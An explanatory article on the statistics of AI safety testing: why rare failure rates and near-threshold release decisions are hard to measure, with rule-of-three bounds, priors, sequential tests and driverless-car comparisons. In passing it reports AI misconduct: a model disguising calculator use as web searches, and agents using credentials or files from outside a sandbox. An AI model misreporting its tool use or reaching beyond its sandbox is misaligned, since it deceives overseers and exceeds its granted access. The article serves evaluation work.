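# Why safety measurements are least precise for rare failures and close decisions

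## What a failure rate is and what makes a measurement of it noisy

AI companies and outside researchers test AI systems to learn how often the systems do something harmful or unwanted, such as giving instructions for a crime or a false account of the tools they used. Most of these systems are language models, which write text in reply to a prompt, either as chatbots or as agents that operate other software. The tests often measure a failure rate, which is the probability that a system does a specified bad thing on an input drawn from a specified population. Developers use failure rates to decide whether to release a model and to compare it with the previous one. Safer models fail less often, and rarer failures take more testing to measure. Measurement is also difficult when a system is close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable, because even a modest error can change the decision.

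### The basic terms

If a courier breaks one parcel in fifty, their failure rate is 2% for their usual mix of parcels. This mix is the input distribution, meaning the inputs a system receives and how often it receives each kind. In December people post more glassware, so the failure rate rises even though the courier drives the same way. A chatbot's failure rate also depends on its inputs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took a uniform sample of past user messages to OpenAI's ChatGPT and had a newer model answer them. They excluded business customers, programmers' API traffic and conversations with file attachments, so their failure rates describe only the remaining traffic.

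Nobody can look up the true failure rate, so it has to be estimated. A shop might open 1,000 parcels and divide the number of broken ones by 1,000. That rule is an estimator, a rule for calculating an estimate of the failure rate from test results. Plain sampling means running a system on ordinary draws from the input distribution and counting failures. Other estimators can use the same counts. When Williams and colleagues compare rates as ratios, they add half a failure to the count and one to the number of tests. Zero failures in 2,000 runs then gives a rate of 0.00025, which avoids dividing by zero.

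A second batch of 1,000 parcels will usually give a different count from the first. The shop should expect about 20 broken parcels, but 16 or 24 would not be unusual. Variance measures this scatter as the average squared distance between an estimate and the estimator's long-run mean. Its square root, the standard error, is easier to read because it is in the same units as the rate. A confidence interval expresses the scatter as a range, computed so that over repeated tests it contains the true value a stated share of the time. For 20 broken parcels in 1,000, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about 1.1% to 2.9%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the interval for a language model that produced ten harmful answers in 10,000 tries. After correcting an exponent error in the printed upper limit, the interval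 runs from 4.8 to 18 per 10,000, so even with that many tries the upper limit is almost four times the lower.

Bias is the part of the error that does not average out over repeated tests. If the shop opens its parcels at the depot, before the van ride, it misses everything that breaks on the road, no matter how many parcels it opens.

Somebody also has to decide whether a crushed corner counts as "broken". In AI testing, the grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. A threshold is the value of a rate or score at which a decision changes, like the 3% breakage at which the shop would switch couriers. Graders often give scores, so somebody has to choose the threshold at which a score counts as a failure. Angell and colleagues graded answers for harm with a model that has five possible scores from 0 to 1, and they counted 0.75 and above as harmful.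 With a threshold of 0.5, the measured rate would have been at least as high, with no change in the model being tested.

### The standard error of a proportion

How much should an estimate from plain sampling scatter? Write each test as 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not. With failure rate p, the average of this number is p and its variance is p(1 − p). If the n tests are independent, their variances add up, so the total count has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n to get a rate divides the variance by n². What remains is p(1 − p)/n, and so

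standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

The relative error of an estimated failure rate is the typical size of the estimate's error divided by the true failure rate. With 1,000 tests and a true failure rate of 0.2, the standard error is √(0.16/1,000), or about 0.013, which is a relative error of about 6%. At a true failure rate of 0.0001, the standard error is only about 0.000316, but the relative error is about 316%.

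| True failure rate | Expected failures in 1,000 tests | Standard error | Relative error | Tests for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.016 | 3% | 100 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 0.013 | 6% | 400 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.003 | 31% | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 100% | 99,900 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.0003 | 316% | 999,900 |

Absolute error, the plain standard error, is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks as failures become rare, so in absolute terms testers measure the safest system most precisely. Relative error, which is the standard error divided by p, grows as failures become rarer. It equals √((1 − p)/(np)), which for small p is close to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. A tester who wants a relative error of 10% therefore needs to run enough tests to collect about a hundred failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026)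 states that, at fixed relative precision, the number of runs that somebody has to grade is inversely proportional to the failure rate.

The bottom row of the table is worse than a reader might guess from "316%". When the true rate is 0.0001, about nine out of ten batches of 1,000 tests contain no failures, so the estimate is zero. Nearly all the other batches contain exactly one, so the estimate is 0.001, which is ten times too high. No batch of this size can give an estimate close to the true rate. The estimator is still unbiased, because its estimates average out to 0.0001 over many batches, but that doesn't help a developer who has only one batch.

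### When relative error is the one that matters

For some purposes, a small absolute error is enough. Suppose a team only wants to know whether a tool fails on more than 1% of inputs. If it runs 1,000 tests and sees at most one failure, there is little doubt that the rate is below 1%. The decision is the same whether the true rate is 0.01% or 0.04%.

It does make a difference once somebody multiplies the rate by a large number of uses. Expected incidents equal the failure rate times the exposure, meaning the number of occasions on which the system could fail. Angell and colleagues give the simplest case: a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, produce on average one harmful answer a day. (Their formula runs this average together with the chance of at least one such answer on a given day, which is about 63%.)

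Real exposure is much larger. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. The number is probably higher now, since ChatGPT had some 700 million weekly users then and has over a billion users according to a September 2026 engineering post, OpenAI's *Rapidly scaling online storage to serve over 1 billion ChatGPT users*. Even at 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 2,500 incidents a day, and a rate of one in 100,000 means 25,000. The two rates differ by only 0.000009, which is too small to see on a chart of test scores, but mistaking one for the other makes the expected number of incidents wrong by a factor of ten.

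The failure rate and the exposure have to refer to the same inputs. A failure rate for medical questions should be multiplied by the number of medical questions. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that these make up more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages, or billions a week. Multiplying the same rate by all messages would inflate the expected number of incidents up to twentyfold.

The case for relative error depends on the severity of failures as well as on exposure. Over 2.5 billion messages, the standard error of 0.013 at a 20% failure rate corresponds to about 32 million incidents, and the standard error of 0.0003 at the rare rate to only about 790,000, so the number of common failures is still more uncertain. But people tolerate a 20% failure rate only where each failure does little harm, such as a clumsy answer that the user can ask for again. Developers try to push failure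 rates down to one in 10,000 or one in a million when a single case can do serious damage. If the rate that people tolerate is inversely proportional to the damage per case, then the uncertainty about total harm is proportional to the standard error divided by the rate, which is the relative error.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work by Williams and colleagues, reports accuracy as a ratio. The median error across its forecasts is 1.5-fold, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be estimated as 15 or 6.67 in 100,000. In these experiments, the method could not be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure at exactly that rate would happen 12,500 times a day across all of ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic. OpenAI also mentions a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.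 A sample of one million conversations has about a one in ten chance of containing any cases of it.

### Noise and bias

All the error in the table above is noise. More tests reduce it, but slowly, since halving the standard error takes four times as many tests. The average squared error of an estimate equals its variance, which comes from this noise, plus the square of its bias. As n grows, the variance goes to zero but the bias stays, so a very large biased test gives a narrow confidence interval around the wrong number.

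The largest prediction error that Williams and colleagues report for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages and measured 35.2 in real traffic. (They fixed the prediction before they looked at the real figures, but it included a change to their method that they made after the model's release.) Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. At a true rate of 35.2, a sample of 100,000 messages would contain about 35 cases, give or take 6, and a count of two is far outside that range. Simulating a hundred times as many messages would have reduced the uncertainty around the 1.7 estimate without moving it closer to 35.2.

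To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own deployment again. The inputs were then from the right traffic, so any remaining gap had to come from the test environment, such as tools that responded differently from the live ones. For calculator hacking, as for most of the largest errors, the environment appeared to be the main cause. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers also note that errors from the environment and from outdated inputs can partly cancel, so an accurate forecast is only weak evidence that the inputs and environment were unbiased.

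Bias can also enter before anyone runs a test. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses a public collection of sessions between people and AI coding agents, and counts a session as failed if its success score is below 70. Of 5,001 sessions, 1,033 failed, a rate of 20.7% with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. But the researchers had first removed 795 sessions that contained no response from the assistant, which was reasonable for studying kinds of failure. Someone measuring how often users get nothing useful might count all of those as failures and get 31.5%. Counting them all as successes would give 17.8%. The choice of population moves the result by more than ten times the standard error, and confidence intervals computed from the 5,001 sessions don't account for this.

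Some biases shrink as the number of tests grows. For example, Williams and colleagues add half a failure to each count. With 1,000 tests and a true rate of 0.0001, this raises the average estimate to 0.0006, six times the true rate, but with ten million tests it hardly matters. Biases from the grader, the test environment or the choice of inputs don't tend to shrink with more tests.

### What the claim consists of

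The statement that safety measurements are least precise for rare failures and close decisions contains several claims, any of which could be false while the others are true.

1. **Testers observe few failures.** This is a matter of noise, and enough testing cures it, at a price. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate* describes the usual outcome for rare failures: 2,000 runs per model typically return none, "but zero is not a rate". With no failures from either of two models, the researchers could not tell whether further training had made failures rarer. The proposition loses its force if testers can make failures common on purpose and then correct for having done so, which is the idea behind importance sampling.

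2. **Decisions turn on small differences.** Closeness to a threshold adds no error to a measurement. It lowers the amount of error that a tester can afford, and it does so for common failures too. If the limit is 21% and the true rate 20%, the standard error from 1,000 tests is larger than the gap. Williams and colleagues found that their forecasts of whether a behavior would become more or less common were more often right when the real change was larger.

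3. **Graders and monitors make errors of their own.** A monitor is a system that scores live activity and flags what looks harmful. Angell and colleagues list fallible grading models among the limits of their method, and Williams and colleagues write that their graders, though validated, may be imperfect. For rare failures a great deal depends on the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that a grader or monitor wrongly flags, and on whether it is small compared with the failure rate itself.

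4. **The tested inputs differ from the real ones.** OpenAI describes the usual pre-release tests as a mix of prompts that testers select for being difficult, severe or adversarial. Such a set turns up failures faster than ordinary traffic does, which helps with the shortage of failures, but the rate it gives is a rate for that set. Getting from there to the rate in deployment takes either a known relation between the two sets of inputs or an assumption about it.

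## What a finite number of tests shows about rare failures

For rare failures, the relative error of plain sampling is about 1/√(np), where n is the number of tests and p is the failure rate. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100/p tests, which is 100 billion tests for a failure rate of one in a billion. ChatGPT received 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so all of its traffic would take 40 days to supply that many tests, and someone would have to grade every answer.

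Less precise estimates need far fewer tests. A relative error of 50% takes only 4/p tests, where p is the probability of failure. With fewer tests than that, the formula becomes less reliable because the count is so often zero. In 1/p tests, the expected number of failures is one, but there is a 37% chance of seeing none. For this reason, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling, which needs far fewer samples, to estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion.

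### When no test fails

A system with failure rate p gets through n independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the rate, the less likely the clean run, so a clean run is evidence against high rates. By the usual convention, testers reject every rate at which a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that survives solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues gave the rule for samples of more than 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), and urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero.

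Ten thousand tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. With 2.5 billion messages a day, that rate would produce 750,000 daily failures. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate*, each model had 2,000 runs without a failure, which is consistent with a rate of 15 in 10,000.

A tester who wants 99% confidence has to replace the 3 with 4.6. At 95% confidence, the 3 rises to 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in 10,000, a team therefore needs 30,000 tests if none fails and about 47,000 if one does. The 95% describes the method and not the particular system. If the true rate were 3 in 10,000, about one team in twenty would see no failures in 10,000 tests by luck.

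### When a few tests fail

The usual approximation for a 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly when there are few failures. With one failure in 10,000 tests, the lower end of the interval is a negative failure rate. With no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval contains only zero.

The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval comes directly from the binomial probabilities. For ten failures in 10,000 tests, the upper limit is 18 per 10,000, the failure rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing ten or fewer failures. The lower limit is 4.8 per 10,000, the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing ten or more.

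| Failures in 10,000 tests | Usual approximation (per 10,000) | Exact 95% interval (per 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | −0.96 to 3.0 | 0.025 to 5.6 |
| 3 | −0.39 to 6.4 | 0.62 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 3.8 to 16 | 4.8 to 18 |
| 30 | 19 to 41 | 20 to 43 |

The approximation puts both ends of the interval too low, and the upper end matters more for safety. By 30 failures, the two intervals are nearly the same. The upper limit in the top row is 3.7, while the rule of three gives 3, because the two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side and the rule of three puts the whole 5% on the upper side. Either method is valid, but a developer comparing two runs with no failures should use the same one for both.

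### How far the answer depends on prior belief

The probability that a system is safe comes from a Bayesian calculation, not from a confidence limit. The calculation starts from a prior, a distribution expressing what the analyst believed about the failure rate before the tests, and updates it with the results. If the tests produce no failures, the results provide so little information about very low rates that much of the answer depends on the prior.

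*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) illustrates this with an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An old X-ray contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, or 0.15%. Doctors give a new agent to 167 patients and see no reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could still be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old one.

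Their priors are beta distributions, with two parameters a and b. Such a prior is about equivalent to having seen a failures in a + b earlier tests, and n tests without a failure add n to b. With a = b = 1, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the rate has a 95% chance of being below 1.8%, as in the rule of three. With a = b = 0.5, another standard choice for expressing ignorance, the limit is about 1.1%. It shrinks towards zero as a and b do. Priors meant to express ignorance therefore give different limits, and none is believable here, since each gives even odds, before any testing, that the drug harms more than half of all patients.

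An analyst who expects the new agent to resemble the old one gets a much lower limit. Winkler and his co-authors try a prior whose mean is the old agent's risk, 0.15%, and which gives a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. With that prior, the limit after 167 clean cases is 0.11%, a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure. Almost all of that difference comes from the assumed resemblance. The equivalent assumption for AI is that a new model behaves like its predecessor, which is easier to defend for a minor update than for a model trained with a new method.

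Using the upper limit as a cautious estimate can also understate a danger. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 13,000 for the test's false-positive rate. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000, so the chance that Casey had it would be 1.8% using the upper limit and 100% using the observed false-positive rate of zero. Winkler and colleagues formed a prior with the help of medical experts, and the resulting average false-positive rate of one in 14,000 gives a chance of 5.3%, about three times the estimate from the upper limit.

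### One query, 10,000 answers

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, because it normally picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution. Yet most safety tests take only one or a few answers per prompt. Angell and colleagues measured what this misses. They gave five open-weight models with safety training 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, in plain wording without the tricks people use to get around such training. Each model first gave one greedy answer to each request, always taking the most probable next token. It then gave 10,000 answers to each request with ordinary random sampling, for a total of more than 15 million answers across the five models.

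| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that drew at least one answer graded harmful in 10,000 tries, so most of its answers may still have been harmless. If a request has a one in 10,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer, 10,000 answers have a 63% chance of including one. At one in 100,000, the chance is still 10%. The right-hand column therefore groups requests that fail half the time with requests that fail once in 10,000 tries. This is useful for judging what a user could get by asking repeatedly. Forecasting incidents in ordinary traffic requires the average rate per answer, which can be tiny even when the share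 in the table is large. Some answers may also have been graded harmful by mistake, since the grader judged 10,000 of them per request.

The experiment changed both how the model chose words and how many answers it gave, so comparing the two columns doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. But the share of requests with at least one harmful answer kept rising as the model gave more randomly sampled answers, and the change in how it chose words can't explain that rise.

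Repetition also changed the ranking. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie in the greedy column, with five harmful answers each. According to Angell and colleagues, Llama looked safer than Qwen at first but less safe once each request had 1,000 answers. The evidence for the early ranking was weak. Five failures in 313 give an exact confidence interval from about 0.5% to 3.7%, and Olmo's single failure is compatible with a rate of up to 1.8%. One answer per request was enough to identify Llama-3.2-1B as the worst of the five models, but not to rank the other four.

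### Why testing alone cannot establish extremely low rates

Engineers were working with these numbers long before anyone tested a chatbot. The best-known requirement for critical computers in civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that this is not excessive. At that rate, a single system used across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

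In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to verify a very low failure rate by testing. A system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before failing. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years on average. Testing ten thousand copies at once would shorten that to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that cost rarely allows more than ten copies. Either test would yield only one failure, which is a very poor basis for estimating the failure rate.

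Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with a Bayesian calculation. An observer who starts from a particular form of complete ignorance, and then sees a program run for t hours without failing, should give it even odds of surviving another t hours. The observer would therefore have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing to give it even odds of surviving a billion more. A stronger prior helps only if it already assumes the reliability in question. In one of their examples, someone who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million more must believe before testing that the program has even odds of surviving roughly a million hours.

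Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve this problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the rare ones remain. For one command-and-control system in Littlewood and Strigini's paper, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Butler and Finelli assumed that six experimental programs would keep improving at their early rate until they met the aviation standard. Even at that rate, finding just the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

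Another approach is redundancy. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each output, and each fails once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in 10¹² runs, a rate too low to measure directly. But showing that the failures are independent takes just as much testing. Butler and Finelli describe versions that fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often than independence would imply, yet a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and saw far more joint failures than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this is partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. A developer who multiplies the miss rates of a model's safety training, an input filter and a monitor assumes the same unproven independence.

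Not all of this applies to language models. Butler and Finelli concede that a system which handles one input a day, and which a tester can run in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing. A chatbot is closer to this case than to a flight controller, which handles ten inputs a second and can't be tested much faster than real time. Its conversations are separate trials, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. The developer can therefore measure failure rates of one in a million for short conversations, if it can also grade that many. Each trial takes more time and compute when an agent works for hours on a task.

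### What driverless mileage shows

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation argued that human drivers have so few fatal crashes per mile that a driverless test fleet would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to show that it has fewer. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is roughly the US rate. By the rule of three, a fleet needs 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. If it has one fatal crash, it needs about 474 million miles.

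A driverless fleet can now cover such distances. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its fleet covers more than 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026), and at that pace it would have passed 300 million in August.

For injuries the result is already clear. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95%. That implies about 3 crashes where one would expect 58. The exact interval around 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so Waymo's own rate is quite uncertain, but the comparison is still clear because even 8.8 is far below 58. For crashes with any injury, the reduction is 82%, or 841 crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an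 independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published in July, found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

Waymo has had no serious-injury crashes in three cities, but the rule of three gives a different upper bound on the true rate of such crashes in each city.

| City | Miles driven (millions) | Crashes expected at the human rate | Upper limit for Waymo (per million miles) | Human rate (per million miles) | Chance of no crash at the human rate |
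|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.15 | under 0.01% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 15% |

All three count as a "100% reduction" on Waymo's page. The Los Angeles record is strong evidence. In Austin, the conclusion depends on which confidence limit is used, since the two-sided limit of 3.7/n would be just above the human rate. In Atlanta, an average human driver would have had a clean record over the same distance about one time in seven.

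Much as with Atlanta, Waymo does not yet have enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths, so it includes them in the category of serious injury or worse and does not report them separately. Measuring the death rate with a relative error of 10% would take about 100 fatal crashes. At the rate for human drivers, that means 10 billion miles, or 48 years at 4 million miles a week, and longer if the cars are safer than people.

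Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that Waymo's cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, so the rates apply only to roads of that kind. The mileage total also pools many software releases. Waymo defends the pooling as normal in vehicle safety research, and splitting the miles would leave too few for each release. But every new release has its own failure rate and starts with no miles. AI developers have the same problem when they replace a model every few months.

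### What evidence from design can add

Few engineers rely on testing alone. Waymo cites a study that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated Waymo's system in place of one of the human drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but it can't reveal crashes that only a machine would cause, because the sample contains none.

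In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini reviewed the usual kinds of evidence about a design and found that each could only support reliability claims well below the levels sought in aviation. Engineers can make a bridge safer by adding extra strength, but software fails on unusual combinations of events and has no comparable measure of stress. A development method's good record helps only a little. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and the analyst began with no opinion about it, the chance that the next one succeeds is 11/12. Combining such a record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, though Littlewood and Strigini did not consider the improvement dramatic.

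*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back after 20 years, puts more weight on a different use of the same evidence. It points out that avoiding bugs and proving their absence supports the claim that a program has no relevant fault, but gives little evidence about whether the failure rate is below a particular small number. The paper calls the strength of support for the first claim the "probability of perfection".

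Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a program cannot fail in a certain way, and thinks that if it can, every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After 10,000 clean tests, the chance of a failure on the next run is about one in a billion. Without the initial 90% confidence, the same calculation gives one in 10,000. But the size of this improvement depends on how often faulty programs fail. If they typically fail once in a million runs, 10,000 clean tests barely distinguish them from perfect ones, and the chance of a failure on the next run stays at about one in ten million, almost the same as before testing.

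Littlewood and Strigini also reject the claim, which others had attributed to them, that nobody can ever establish a failure probability below one in 10,000 or 100,000. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Cheap computing has also moved the limit by letting engineers simulate enormous numbers of tests. Littlewood and Strigini expect the doubt to shift to whether the test setup is faithful and whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

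A language model is hard to call perfect, because a model that samples from its full probability distribution gives every possible answer some chance, however small. The claim of perfection is more plausible for the ordinary software around a model. A permission check that stops an agent from deleting files can be free of faults, and a proof can support that claim. But the proof covers only a formal description of the check and its surroundings, a limit that Littlewood and Strigini warned applies to proofs in general. It gives no protection against a way of deleting files that the description leaves out.

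## Decisions close to a threshold

A developer that refuses to release any system failing more than once in 10,000 inputs only needs to know whether a system's failure rate is above or below that limit. This is easy to determine for a system far below the limit and hard for one just below it, even when the two estimates are equally precise.

### How the number of tests grows

Before testing, the developer has to choose how often it is willing to be wrong. A common choice is 95% confidence and 80% power. With 95% confidence, a system that fails at exactly the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. With 80% power, a system with a specified failure rate below the limit has at least an 80% chance of passing.

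Running 30,000 tests is enough only if none fails, so a system with a true failure rate of 0.1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, has a 26% chance of not passing. With 47,000 tests and one failure allowed, that chance falls to 8%.

A system with a true rate of 0.8 in 10,000 is also acceptable, but it would pass the same test only 11% of the time. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the developer needs about 1.4 million tests and has to allow up to 121 failures. Over that many tests, a system at the limit fails 141 times on average and this one fails 113 times. Either count typically varies by 11 or 12 by chance, which is small enough relative to the gap of 28 that the developer can usually tell the two systems apart.

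| True rate (per 10,000) | Distance to the limit (per 10,000) | Tests needed | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 47,000 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 194,000 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.4 million | 121 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.9 million | about 550 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 24 million | about 2,300 |

The standard error of a small rate p is about √(p/n). For 95% confidence and 80% power, the distance d between the true rate and the limit has to be about 2.5 standard errors, 1.64 for the confidence and 0.84 for the power. Setting d = 2.5√(p/n) and solving for n gives

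n ≈ 6.2 × p / d².

Halving the distance therefore takes four times as many tests, as the last three rows of the table show. The formula is only approximate in the top rows because there are so few failures.

The system at 0.8 is harder to decide about than the system at 0.1, but not because its estimate is noisier. With 47,000 tests, its relative error is about 52%, compared with about 146% for the system at 0.1.

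Mistakes close to the limit matter little if the harm of a wrong decision is proportional to the true rate's distance from the limit. A system that fails 1.01 times in 10,000 is then barely worse than one that fails 0.99 times. The expected loss is the distance multiplied by the chance of deciding wrongly. For a developer that simply goes by the estimate, this loss is largest when the true rate is about three quarters of a standard error from the limit, and it falls to zero as the true rate gets closer to the limit. Such a developer can stop testing once the standard error is small compared with any difference it cares about. Borderline mistakes can still matter when crossing the limit has consequences of its own, for example because a law or a public commitment attaches duties to it.

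### Stopping when the evidence is clear

In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald published a method in which the results determine when testing stops. The tester chooses one failure rate low enough to accept and another high enough to reject; either decision is acceptable for rates in between. After each test, the tester updates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far under the higher rate divided by their probability under the lower one. Testing stops when the ratio is high enough to reject the system or low enough to accept it.

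Suppose the good failure rate is 0.5 in 10,000, the bad rate is 1 in 10,000, and the risk of error at each is 5%. Testing stops when the likelihood ratio of the bad rate to the good rate reaches 19, which rejects the system, or 1/19, which passes it. Each failure doubles the ratio, and each clean test shrinks it by one part in 20,000. A system that never fails passes after about 59,000 tests. Each failure along the way adds about 14,000 more, and five failures in the first 10,000 tests are enough to reject it.

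| True rate (per 10,000) | Average length of the sequential test |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68,000 |
| 0.5 | 173,000 |
| 0.72 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 137,000 |
| 2 | 33,000 |

These lengths come from Wald's approximations, which ignore how far the last result carries the ratio past the stopping point. A fixed-length test with the same two risks takes 314,000 runs whatever the true rate is, so the sequential test saves the most runs on systems that are clearly good or clearly bad.

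The average length peaks between the two named rates because the evidence cancels out there. At 0.72 in 10,000, the occasional jump in the logarithm of the ratio after a failure offsets, on average, its slow decline over clean tests. The test then ends only when chance carries the ratio to one of the stopping points. At any other rate, the ratio drifts steadily in one direction.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error risks is shorter on average at either of the two named rates. Their proof doesn't cover the rates in between, where a single run can last much longer than the fixed test. Testers often set a maximum length and accept a somewhat higher risk of error. They shouldn't check an ordinary confidence interval after every batch and stop the first time it falls below the limit, because each check gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck and the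 ordinary interval doesn't account for that.

### Systems that just pass

A developer that tests many candidates is also more likely to see one pass by luck. For example, a developer might put twenty variants of a model through the test with 47,000 runs and one allowed failure. If every variant fails at exactly 1 in 10,000, each has a 5% chance of passing, so there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, even if every test is run correctly. A variant that passes will have a measured rate of at most 0.21 in 10,000, about a fifth of its true rate.

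Candidates usually differ in their true failure rates, and the size of the effect then depends on how much of the spread in results is real. Suppose a developer's candidates have true failure rates that average 24%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the limit is 21%. The developer runs 1,000 tests on each, and one candidate scores 20.9%. Noise accounts for about 31% of the variance in the scores, so on average 31% of a candidate's lead over the average score is luck. This candidate scored 3.1 points better than average, so the best guess for its true rate is 21.9%. If the true rates follow a bell curve, there is a nearly four in five chance that its true rate is over the limit.

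The result changes if the typical candidate is well below the limit. If candidates average 18%, a score of 20.9% is probably too high by chance, and the best guess for that system's true rate is about 20.1%. So a system that narrowly passes is not always worse than its score. Among all the systems that pass, though, the average true rate is higher than the average measured rate, because some passed only by luck.

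A fresh test of the chosen system removes this bias, as long as the developer doesn't go back to the other candidates after a poor result.

### Two models with nearly the same rate

A comparison between two models is also a decision near a threshold, with the threshold at a difference of zero. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, describes a test in which the AI company Anthropic ran its models as agents in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. The newly released Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

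A couple of dozen scenarios per model are enough to separate 3.1% from 39%. For 3.1% and 3.3%, both measurements contribute noise, and either model could turn out to be the better one, which raises the 1.64 for confidence to 1.96. The number of independent scenarios needed per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.031 × 0.969 + 0.033 × 0.967) / 0.002² ≈ 120,000.

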